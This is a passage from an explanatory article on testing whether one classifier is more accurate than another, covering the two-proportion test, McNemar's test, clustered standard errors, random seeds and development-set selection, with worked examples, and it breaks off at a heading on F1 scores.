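# Testing whether one classifier is more accurate than another: proportion tests, random seeds and selection on a development set

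## What does it mean for one classifier to be more accurate than another?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an item, such as an email or an image of a blood cell, to one of a fixed set of classes. A common example is spam filtering, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) treats as a choice between two classes, spam and not-spam. Many classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which people label examples with the correct class and an algorithm learns from them how to label new ones. Researchers who propose a new method usually support it by showing that its classifier gets more items right than a competing method's. How much such a comparison proves depends partly on statistics and partly on exactly what the researchers claim to have compared.

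Accuracy is the proportion of items that a classifier gets right. Take a test set of 2,000 labelled items and two classifiers, A and B. A labels 1,740 of them correctly, an accuracy of 87%, and B labels 1,700 correctly, or 85%. Mostly they succeed and fail on the same items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,620 | 120 | 1,740 |
| A wrong | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

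They disagree on 200 items, of which A alone gets 120 right and B alone gets 80. Statisticians call these the discordant items.

A labels 40 more of these 2,000 items correctly than B does, but people who compare classifiers want to know how they would do on items not yet collected. A classifier's true accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels an item drawn at random from the whole population of such items. A's 87% is a measured accuracy, an estimate of its true accuracy from a sample. Another 2,000 items from the same source would have given A a different score, perhaps 86.2% or 87.9%. The part of a score that is due to which items happen to be in the sample is its sampling error.

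The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction for tests of language models in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy also includes the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions.

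To get an honest estimate, researchers divide their labelled data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule that anything goes on the training set, while models are ranked by their scores on the test set. Most projects need a third part, because somebody must choose training settings such as the learning rate (how far the algorithm moves at each correction). If researchers chose these by looking at test scores, they would pick some settings that were merely lucky on those items, and would have no fresh items left to check them on. So they choose between runs or settings on a development set, also known as a validation set, which consists of labelled items kept out of training. In the example it has 1,000 items. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw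 Conclusions*, trace this arrangement to a 2006 textbook by Christopher Bishop, where the test set is used only for the final evaluation of the model that did best on the validation set.

Training also involves chance. A neural network begins with random values for its weights, the adjustable numbers that training then improves. Training usually goes through the examples in random order, and some networks switch off randomly chosen units as they learn. All this randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator, and the random seed is the number that starts the generator. With a new seed, the same code and data yield a different classifier that makes different mistakes. Reusing a seed does not always reproduce the same classifier. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) notes that the software library TensorFlow has a history of producing different results from identical seeds,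 especially on graphics processors. Suppose that in the example two runs of the same recipe with different seeds disagree on 10% of items, and that the true accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The two runs then disagree on 200 of the 2,000 items, the same number as A and B.

### A trained model and a training method

"A is more accurate than B" can be a claim about two trained models or about two training methods. A trained model is the fixed classifier produced by a single training run. A training method is the combination of architecture, data, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and settings, and it yields a different trained model on each run.

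Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two examples to distinguish choosing a classifier from choosing a learning algorithm. In the first, a company wants to sell an instrument that classifies blood cells. It collects cells, has an expert label them, trains a classifier and builds it into the instrument. Every customer gets that same classifier, so the company needs the best trained model it can find, and how the model was produced hardly matters. In the second, the product is an email program that learns to filter junk. Users flag the messages they don't want, and the program occasionally retrains on them. The company ships an algorithm and never sees most of the classifiers it will produce, so it needs to know which algorithm tends to produce accurate ones.

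Dietterich lists nine statistical questions. Eight are about a single application, and they differ in whether they concern classifiers or algorithms, whether the aim is to estimate an accuracy or to choose between two candidates, and whether data are plentiful or scarce. The ninth is which of two algorithms will do better on new kinds of application, which Dietterich thinks is perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. Choosing between two classifiers is among the easier questions when there is a separate test set, because a single test on that set is enough. Choosing between two algorithms, even with plenty of data, requires training each of them several times on different training sets and allowing for how much the results vary.

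Later papers use other names for the same distinction. Reimers and Gurevych distinguish a "model" from a "learning approach", and Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an "artifact" from the "procedure" that made it. Thousands of papers had started from the one set of weights Google released for its language model BERT, so it was hard to tell which findings reflected BERT's design and which were quirks of those weights. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies that differed only in initial weights and data order. Each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised processors, which helps explain why such replications are rare.

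In their notation, acc(f) is the true accuracy of a trained model f, and f_S is the model that a method produces with seed S. The accuracy of the method is the average of acc(f_S) over all the seeds one might have used. Suppose methods A and B both average 86%, but A's run was slightly lucky and produced a model with a true accuracy of 86.5%, while B's was slightly unlucky and produced one with 85.5%. A's model is better than B's on any number of new items, even though method A is no better than method B. A better method can also produce a worse model if its run is unlucky.

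There is some disagreement about what to average over. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) defines an algorithm's accuracy as its expected accuracy over all possible data sets, which is close to what Dietterich had in mind. Bethard objects to varying only the seed, because an architecture can also produce different models through changes to the learning rate and other hyperparameters, and seeds give only "a small biased slice" of this family. This seems right when the claim is about an architecture in general. But if the claim is about a training recipe whose data and settings are already fixed, only the seed is left to vary, and the average over seeds is the natural summary.

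Papers easily slip from claiming that one trained model scored higher to claiming that the method behind it is better. Reimers and Gurevych cite the organisers of a 2017 competition on judging sentence similarity, who concluded that the winning team's model was "the best overall system", and a 2015 paper that called the winner of an image-recognition contest the "year's best approach". *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same slip in its own research. The researchers had been judging one recipe worse than another because it scored lower, which assumes that a recipe would get the same score if run twice. When they varied the seed, the variance between training runs was about double the sampling variance.

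### Where the chance comes in

Dietterich names four sources of random variation that a comparison must account for. The first is the choice of test items. One classifier may score higher on a particular test set even though the two would perform identically on the whole population, and small test sets make this worse. The second is the choice of training data. With some algorithms, such as decision trees, adding or deleting a few examples can greatly change the resulting classifier. The third is randomness inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's random initial weights, which the seed controls. The fourth is label noise. If 3% of the test items (60 out of 2,000) have random wrong labels, no algorithm can be expected to score above 97%.

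For a claim about two trained models, only the test items and their labels are still subject to chance, and a researcher can judge from the size of the test set how much those could matter. A claim about training methods must also account for variation from the training data and the random seed. Dietterich argues that this requires running each algorithm several times and measuring how much the accuracy varies. Many comparisons use a public benchmark with a fixed training set, so they don't measure variation from the training data. The variation they do measure between runs comes mostly from the seed, and their conclusions hold only for that training set.

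### The terms of a statistical test

A test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. When researchers compare a new system with an older baseline, as in the University of Cambridge's *Statistical significance for practical experiments*, the null hypothesis is that the two perform equally well. This hypothesis can be about the trained models or about the methods used to train them. Dietterich's null hypothesis is about methods, and says that two algorithms given a randomly drawn training set of a fixed size have the same probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn item.

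The researcher then computes a test statistic from the data, a number that grows as the result moves away from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, because a small p-value only shows that the data are unusual under the null hypothesis and the other assumptions together, not which of them is wrong. If the p-value is no higher than the significance level, a cut-off chosen in advance and usually 0.05, the researcher calls the difference statistically significant.

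The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is how often a test finds a difference when there is none. It should match the significance level, and does if the test's assumptions hold. Dietterich compared five tests largely by checking whether their false-positive rates matched the significance level, and advised against the two-proportion test described below. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the difference. If the assumptions hold, the procedure that computes it would include the true value in 95% of repeated uses.

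The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 for A against B does not mean there is a 97% chance that A is better. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings of these terms in every group.

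### The common procedure

Details vary from paper to paper, but a common way of comparing two training methods runs as follows.

1. Train each method a few times, changing only the random seed.
2. Score every run on the 1,000 development items and keep, for each method, the run with the highest accuracy. This is best-of-k selection, where k is the number of runs.
3. Score the two surviving models once on the 2,000 test items. These are the A and B of the example, with 1,740 and 1,700 correct.
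4. Apply a two-proportion test to the 87% and the 85%. It treats them as independent binomial proportions, as if each were the share of heads in its own separate series of coin tosses.
5. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, report that method A is more accurate than method B.

Reimers and Gurevych describe this as standard in shared tasks, where teams tune their systems on common data and submit one for scoring, though the organisers often use other significance tests at the fourth step. Of 85 articles on language processing from 2015 to 2021 that Bethard read, 12 used seeds to select a model in this way, and 24 used a single fixed seed. More recently, *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) trained with seven seeds in each of several subject domains, kept the one with the highest validation accuracy and used it for all later experiments. It chose seed 2024 for the compliance domain, 789 for the academic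 one and 456 for finance, as one would expect if no seed is good in itself.

Papers most often leave out the fourth step. According to a University of Cambridge handout, a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues found that, of 180 experimental papers at a leading language-processing conference in 2017, 63 reported a significance test and 36 did so correctly. Researchers who do test have long used the two-proportion test. Dietterich admitted that he had used it, and Raschka, in *Model evaluation, model selection, and algorithm selection in machine learning*, calls it the most straightforward option "but certainly not the best".

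Bethard seems to disagree with Reimers and Gurevych about this procedure, mostly about the fifth step. Bethard lists keeping the best seed on the validation set among the safe uses of seeds, whereas Reimers and Gurevych consider the whole procedure unfit for comparing learning approaches. Bethard accepts that a researcher can find a good model this way and then test whether it outperforms the best model found for a rival architecture, which is a claim about two trained models. Reimers and Gurevych agree that a significance test can support that claim, but they reject the inference from a better model to a better approach. The two-proportion test uses only the numbers 1,740, 1,700 and 2,000, which carry no information about how much the results of two runs of method A would have differed. The development scores of the discarded runs carry some of that information, but the procedure makes no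 further use of them.

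## How does the test for a difference between two proportions work?

The two-proportion test compares the gap between two measured accuracies with the gaps that sampling error alone would produce. For A and B, it compares their 2-point gap with the gaps that would typically appear between two equally accurate classifiers on test sets of 2,000 items.

### From counting correct answers to a z-score

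Each item scores 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the classifier's true accuracy is π, this score has a mean of π and a variance of π(1 − π). The variance is largest when π is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%, where the outcome is certain. Over n independent items, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability π. Variances of independent quantities add, so the count has a variance of nπ(1 − π). The measured accuracy is the count divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and gives π(1 − π)/n.

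A classifier with a true accuracy of 87% would get an average of 1,740 items right on test sets of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 15 items, or 0.75 points. The standard deviation of an estimate is its standard error. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent scores has a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution. So on about 95% of test sets, this classifier would score within 1.96 standard errors of 87%, roughly between 85.5% and 88.5%.

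The gap between two classifiers is less certain than either score, because luck can move both ends of it. If the scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The null hypothesis is that the two true accuracies are equal, so the test needs only one value for π, and the natural estimate pools all the answers: 3,440 right out of 4,000, or 86%. Writing p for this pooled accuracy, the test statistic is

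z = (pA − pB) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

In the example, the denominator is √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 2,000), a standard error of 1.10 percentage points, and z is 2 / 1.10 = 1.82. If the null hypothesis is true, z roughly follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is at least 1.82 away from zero in either direction about 7% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.07, and the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

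When the two test sets differ in size, 1/nA + 1/nB replaces 2/n, as Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* shows. This term is worth checking in formulas copied from teaching material, because it can be misprinted. Raschka (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Algorithm Comparison*, gives the correct simplified formula for equal sizes but mistakenly divides by nA + nB in the general one. With two samples of 2,000, this error would halve the standard error and raise z from 1.82 to 3.65.

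The prop.test function in R returns a p-value of 0.076 for the example instead of 0.068, because by default it applies a continuity correction to allow for the fact that counts move in whole steps. A one-sided test, which counts only results in A's favour, gives 0.034. Greenland and colleagues consider one-sided p-values appropriate when the question is one-sided, such as whether a new drug is at least as good as the standard one. But a researcher who picks the side after seeing which classifier is ahead doubles the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%.

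### The confidence interval, and why overlap misleads

A confidence interval for the difference doesn't depend on the accuracies being equal, so there is no reason to pool them. Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* uses the pooled estimate for the test and separate estimates for the interval. The unpooled standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13/2,000 + 0.85 × 0.15/2,000), which is again 1.10 points because the two accuracies are so close. The 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 4.15 points. This is more informative than "not significant" because it shows that a 4-point lead for A fits the data as well as no lead. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the test found the classifiers equally accurate.

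Papers often give each classifier its own interval instead, and readers check whether the two overlap. However, the intervals can overlap even when the test finds a significant difference. Here A's interval is 85.5% to 88.5% and B's is 83.4% to 86.6%, so they overlap, and the difference isn't significant. If A had got 1,750 items right, or 87.5%, its interval would start at 86.05%, still below the top of B's, but z would be 2.30 and the p-value 0.02.

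Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the test finds a difference. Checking for overlap adds the two margins of error, but the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is always smaller than their sum. Here the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.0 points, while a gap of about 2.15 points is enough for the test to find a difference. Greenland and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap but the p-value for the difference is 0.03.

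Raschka describes checking for overlap as analogous to computing z, but this is right in only one direction. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, but if they do, it may or may not be. Greenland and colleagues point out that the difference is not significant when one interval contains the other classifier's measured accuracy. Neither rule shows whether the difference between A and B is significant, because their intervals overlap but neither contains the other's measured accuracy.

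Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, found that checking whether two confidence intervals overlap gives fewer false positives than the test but misses more real differences. They advise against using the overlap check for formal testing unless the information needed for a proper test is missing. When two classifiers have equal true accuracies and equal standard errors, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, which simulated the check for other kinds of data, found that 84% intervals came closest to reproducing a test at the 0.05 level. A chart meant for comparison by eye could use 84% intervals, as long as the caption identifies them.

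### Fixed classifiers

The derivation assumes that each classifier has one true accuracy, which is appropriate for a trained model that the researchers did not tune on the test items. When the claim is about training methods, the standard error is too small because it leaves out the variance between random seeds, so the test gives significant results too often.

Randomness in the answers themselves does less harm. A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on each question into the model's average on that question and a random part. If the model answers each question once, the usual standard error already includes the variation from both parts. Asking 500 questions four times each and counting the answers as 2,000 separate items would be a mistake, because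 the four answers to each question are not independent.

### Items that come in groups

Repeated answers are one example of a common problem, which is that test items are often not independent. A reading test may ask five questions about each passage, or a medical test set may contain several images from each patient. A classifier that gets one question about a passage wrong is more likely to get the others wrong, so five questions about one passage provide less information than five questions about different passages. The binomial formula treats them as independent, which makes the standard error too small, and the test too often finds differences that aren't there.

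Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the factor by which the variance grows. Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same group. Suppose each classifier's 2,000 test items were five questions on each of 400 passages, and ρ were 0.25. The design effect would be 2, so the 2,000 items would be about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error of the difference would rise from 1.10 to 1.55 points, and the p-value from 0.07 to 0.20.

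A researcher who has the item-level results can avoid guessing ρ by computing a clustered standard error, a technique that Miller borrows from the social sciences. For one classifier with measured accuracy s̄, it is

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group. At an accuracy of 87%, a pair of wrong answers adds 0.76 to the sum, a pair of right answers adds 0.02, and one of each subtracts 0.11. If the items in a group are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error returns. If they always succeed or fail together, the formula treats each group as one observation. For two classifiers scored on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared clustered standard errors.

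Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's language models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

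By these figures, the 9,622 questions in DROP give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H is also a reading test, but the adjustment for grouping hardly matters there, so it is hard to know in advance how much grouping will reduce precision.

The problem can be much worse when a test set draws on very few sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each template for a school mathematics problem into many variants. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 different templates and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the model's score on the full pool of problems only 51% of the time. Software tasks from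 the same repository were far less alike than variants of the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories, the median ρ across 129 submitted systems was about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need enough groups. When Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole templates, nominal 95% intervals covered the right value 97% of the time with 50 templates but 85% with ten. Resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and nothing useful with one, because differences between groups can't be estimated from a single group. The remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to 93–98%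 on the concentrated sets. It worked for plain accuracy, but not reliably for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

Dependence can also make the ordinary interval too wide. Qiu sorted 500 mathematics problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the right value 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, but only 58% of the time when each sample took all its problems from 12 of the combinations. So a shared label doesn't always call for a correction. The need for one depends on whether a new test set would contain different groups. It would usually contain different passages, but the subjects would stay the same if the designers always include them in the same proportions.

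### Independent scores

Adding the two variances is correct only if the two classifiers' scores are uncorrelated. The scores are usually correlated when both classifiers label the same 2,000 items, because an unusually hard test set lowers both. The exact variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance of the scores. When the classifiers tend to fail on the same items, the covariance is positive, so the two-proportion test overstates the standard error and can miss real differences.

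The test can also err in the other direction if the classifiers have opposite weaknesses. Dietterich simulated two classifiers with the same overall error rate, one weaker on the first half of the population and the other weaker on the second. A sample with too many items from one half favours one classifier, so the test reported false differences more often than its significance level allows. With two real learning algorithms on three data sets, the false-positive rate was acceptable but power was low. Dietterich's explanation is that most algorithms make their mistakes near the boundaries between classes, and so on many of the same items. That seems reasonable for two classifiers trained on the same data, though Dietterich tested only one pair of real algorithms.

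### Small test sets and accuracies near 0% or 100%

The normal distribution approximates the binomial well when n is large and the accuracy is not close to 0 or 1. A common textbook rule, given in OpenStax's *Comparing Two Independent Population Proportions*, is that each sample should have at least five successes and five failures. A and B meet this rule easily, with 260 and 300 failures, but many newer evaluations don't. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), where CLT stands for central limit theorem, cites language-model benchmarks with 15 competition problems or 75 machine-learning contests.

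Suppose classifier A gets 20 out of 20 right on one small sample and classifier B gets 16 out of 20 right on another. The two-proportion test gives z = 2.11 and a p-value of 0.035. The ordinary confidence interval for A's accuracy runs from 100% to 100%, although 20 correct answers can't prove that A never makes a mistake.

Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value directly instead of approximating it with the normal curve. It holds the totals fixed, here 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and works out how often chance alone would divide them between the two samples at least this unevenly. All four errors fall in B's sample in 4,845 of the 91,390 possible arrangements, or 5.3%. Counting the equally uneven case where all four fall in A's sample gives a p-value of 0.106. The test's false-positive rate never exceeds the significance level, but on small samples it is often well below it, which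 makes the test too cautious. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that helps explain this by showing that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with the extreme starting assumption that one classifier is perfect and the other always wrong.

For a single accuracy, the Wilson interval is a better choice than the ordinary one. It contains every true accuracy π that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, using the standard error that π itself implies, √(π(1 − π)/n), instead of the one computed from the measured accuracy. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 100%. Newcombe's interval for a difference combines two Wilson intervals. With lA and uA for the ends of A's interval, and lB and uB for B's, it runs from

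(pA − pB) − √((pA − lA)² + (uB − pB)²) to (pA − pB) + √((uA − pA)² + (pB − lB)²)

In the small example, Newcombe's interval runs from just below zero to 41.6 points, while the ordinary interval, 2.5 to 37.5 points, excludes zero. In the main example, both intervals are −0.15 to 4.15 points to two decimals.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation by simulating 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 items, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Even at 100 items, ordinary 95% intervals for a single accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well at every size. On small samples, intervals for the difference between two independent classifiers also contained the true difference far less than 95% of the time, which makes false positives more likely. For this comparison, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating all accuracies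 as equally likely, updates on the results, draws thousands of plausible pairs of accuracies and takes the interval from their differences. The method also gives the probability that A is better, which is 97.6% in the small example. This probability depends on the starting assumption, but it is what people often mistakenly think a p-value gives.

This conflicts with Miller's recommendation of standard errors based on the central limit theorem mainly when the test set is small. Bowyer and colleagues accept those methods for benchmarks with thousands of items, but decline to name a safe minimum because it depends on the case. Medical statisticians reached a similar view earlier. In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) warn that the ordinary interval for a difference performs poorly unless the sample is large. Since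 the better intervals take no extra effort to compute, there is little reason to work out whether a test set is large enough to do without them. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* compares R packages that provide them.

### When the two-proportion test is the right one

The test fits best when the two classifiers were scored on separate random samples from the same population. An email provider might send each incoming message at random to one of two spam filters and check a sample of each filter's decisions. Each message goes through only one filter, so the scores are independent. The samples can differ in size. If A gets 1,740 of 2,000 messages right and B gets 850 of another 1,000, the accuracies are still 87% and 85%, but the standard error is 1.33 percentage points and the p-value is 0.13.

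The samples need to come from the same population. If A's messages date from this year and B's from last year, a significant difference may only mean that spam has become easier or harder to spot.

The test is also a reasonable fallback when a paper reports a rival classifier's accuracy but not its predictions. Miller notes that the test can compare two published scores even if each came from a different random subset of a benchmark's questions. If both classifiers labelled the same items, the test will probably be too cautious, so a significant difference is more trustworthy than a non-significant one.

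Rounding in published scores can also change the test's result. If a paper reports B's accuracy on 2,000 items as "85%", the actual figure could be anywhere from 84.5% to 85.5%. The p-value against A's 87% could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.17, so the comparison needs B's exact count of correct answers, or at least one more decimal place.

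## What changes when both classifiers are scored on the same items?

A and B labelled the same 2,000 items, so a researcher with both sets of answers can match them item by item. A paired test uses these matched results and here gives a p-value of 0.005, compared with 0.07 from the two-proportion test.

The usual paired test for two accuracies is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the 200 discordant items, those that exactly one classifier got right. A alone got 120 right and B alone got 80 right, so A leads by 40 correct answers. The other 1,800 items, 1,620 that both got right and 180 that both got wrong, do not affect this lead.

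If A and B are equally accurate, an item on which they disagree is as likely to favour one as the other. The number of discordant items that A wins then behaves like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. A won 120, which is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean. Writing b for the number of items that only A got right and c for the number that only B got right, this works out as

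z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 40 / √200 = 2.83

Many programs report the square of this number, χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c), which is 8 here. The chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom then gives the same p-value.

The formula does not include the size of the test set. If A and B had labelled 20,000 items and still disagreed on only 200, split 120 to 80, the p-value would again be 0.005, but A's lead would be 0.2 points instead of 2. A confidence interval also shows the size of the lead. The paired standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, or 0.71 points, so the 95% interval is 0.62 to 3.38 points. Without the pairing, the interval was −0.15 to 4.15 points.

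### Why the two tests disagree

As noted earlier, the exact variance of the difference subtracts twice the covariance of the two scores. When each classifier scores 1 or 0 on an item, the covariance is the probability that both are right minus the product of their accuracies. In the example it is 0.81 − 0.87 × 0.85, or 0.0705, and the variance of the difference on a single item is

0.87 × 0.13 + 0.85 × 0.15 − 2 × 0.0705 = 0.1131 + 0.1275 − 0.1410 = 0.0996

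The two-proportion test leaves out the last term, so it uses a variance of about 0.24 instead of 0.10, which gives a standard error of 1.10 points instead of 0.71.

The two tests are easier to compare when both use counts. Multiplying the top and bottom of the two-proportion formula by n gives

z = (b − c) / √(2np(1 − p))

where p is again the pooled accuracy of 86%. The numerator is the same as in McNemar's test. Under the square root, McNemar's test has the number of discordant items, 200, and the two-proportion test has 2np(1 − p), which is 482. This is how many discordant items there would be if the two classifiers made their mistakes independently. B would then be wrong on 15% of the 1,740 items that A got right, which is 261, and right on 85% of the 260 that A got wrong, which is 221. With 482 discordant items, both tests would give a z of 1.82. In effect, the two-proportion test is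 McNemar's test with a guess in place of the count.

The guess was too high here because A and B tend to fail on the same items. The correlation between their results is 0.59, and the two-proportion test is too cautious whenever this correlation is positive. mlxtend's *mcnemar*, the manual page for a function in a Python library, gives an example with 10,000 items, of which one model gets 9,970 right and the other 9,960. The two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.23 however the models' mistakes overlap. The p-value from the exact form of McNemar's test depends on the overlap. It is 0.006 if the better model gets 11 items right that the other gets wrong, and the other gets 1 right that the better model gets wrong. If those counts are 25 and 15, it is 0.15.

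If two classifiers share fewer mistakes than chance would produce, their errors are negatively correlated and the two-proportion test gives too many false positives. The worst case is two classifiers with the same error rate ε that never fail on the same item. The expected number of discordant items is then 2nε, instead of the 2nε(1 − ε) expected if their errors were independent, so the test understates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ε). A test at the 0.05 level would have a false-positive rate of about 7% at an error rate of 14%, and about 17% at an error rate of 50%. Negative correlation can therefore seriously inflate the false-positive rate only when the classifiers are inaccurate.

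A reader can sometimes tell from published totals alone that a gap is significant. With 1,740 and 1,700 right, A and B could have as few as 40 discordant items, if B failed on everything that A failed on, or as many as 560, if they had no mistakes in common. McNemar's p-value could therefore be anywhere from less than 0.0001 to 0.09. But a gap that is significant with the largest possible number of discordant items is significant however the mistakes overlap. To check, a reader can divide the gap by the square root of the combined number of errors. If a rival made 310 errors to A's 260, the result would be 50/√570, or 2.09, and the p-value would be at most 0.04.

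### Which version of McNemar's test to use

The formula above approximates a count of coin tosses with a smooth curve. The approximation is less accurate when there are few discordant items, and statisticians have proposed three alternatives.

- The continuity-corrected version, which Allen Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it: χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).
- The exact version uses the binomial distribution directly. For A and B it adds up the probabilities of getting 120, 121 and so on up to 200 heads in 200 tosses, and doubles the sum to allow for a lead in either direction.
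- The mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of the observed result, here exactly 120 heads, before doubling.

The table gives the p-values for A and B and for the two splits in mlxtend's example.

| Test | 120 to 80 | 25 to 15 | 11 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion | 0.068 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| McNemar, uncorrected | 0.0047 | 0.11 | 0.0039 |
| McNemar, continuity-corrected | 0.0058 | 0.15 | 0.0094 |
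| McNemar, exact | 0.0057 | 0.15 | 0.0063 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.0047 | 0.12 | 0.0034 |

With 200 discordant items, the choice of version hardly matters. For smaller numbers, the usual advice is to use the exact version, and the threshold in mlxtend is 25 discordant items. Above that threshold, mlxtend's function applies Edwards's correction by default, and Raschka describes the corrected version as more commonly used.

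Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake found that this advice is poor. For *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), they calculated false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using the probabilities of all possible tables instead of simulation. At a significance level of 5%, the exact version's false-positive rate was barely more than 3% even with 100 pairs, and the corrected version's was lower still, so both miss real differences. The uncorrected version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.37%. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as powerful as the uncorrected one. They recommend the mid-p version for any situation, or the uncorrected one if small violations are acceptable, and advise against the other two.

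One of their examples shows that a large sample doesn't remove the problem. Of 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, 65 had a complete response before a further course of treatment and 75 had one after it. Only 22 patients had changed, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse. The p-value is 0.033 with the uncorrected version and 0.035 with the mid-p version, but just above 0.05 with the exact and corrected versions. With fewer than six discordant items, the exact version can't reach the 0.05 level. For example, if there are five discordant items and A wins them all, the exact p-value is 0.063 and the mid-p value is 0.031.

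The mid-p version has become more common since. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that researchers often prefer it for small to moderate samples. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses it to compare classifiers that disagree on fewer than 20 items. But its printed formula subtracts half the probability of the observed result after doubling the one-sided p-value instead of before, so it removes only half as much as it should. For a split of 11 to 1, it gives 0.0049 instead of 0.0034.

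With three or more classifiers, Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to the hypothesis that all of them are equally accurate. Raschka gives an example in which three classifiers get 84, 92 and 92 of 100 items right. Q is 7.5 and the p-value is 0.02, so they are probably not all equally accurate, but the test doesn't identify which ones differ. To find out, Raschka suggests running McNemar's test on each pair with a stricter significance level, for example by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of comparisons. No pair has a p-value below the corrected level of 0.017. The 84% classifier disagrees with one of the 92% classifiers on 12 items, of which it gets 2 right and the other gets 10. It disagrees with the second on 16 items, of which it gets 4 right and the other gets 12. The mid-p values are 0.02 and 0.05, although the accuracy gap is 8 points in both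 comparisons.

### F1 and other scores

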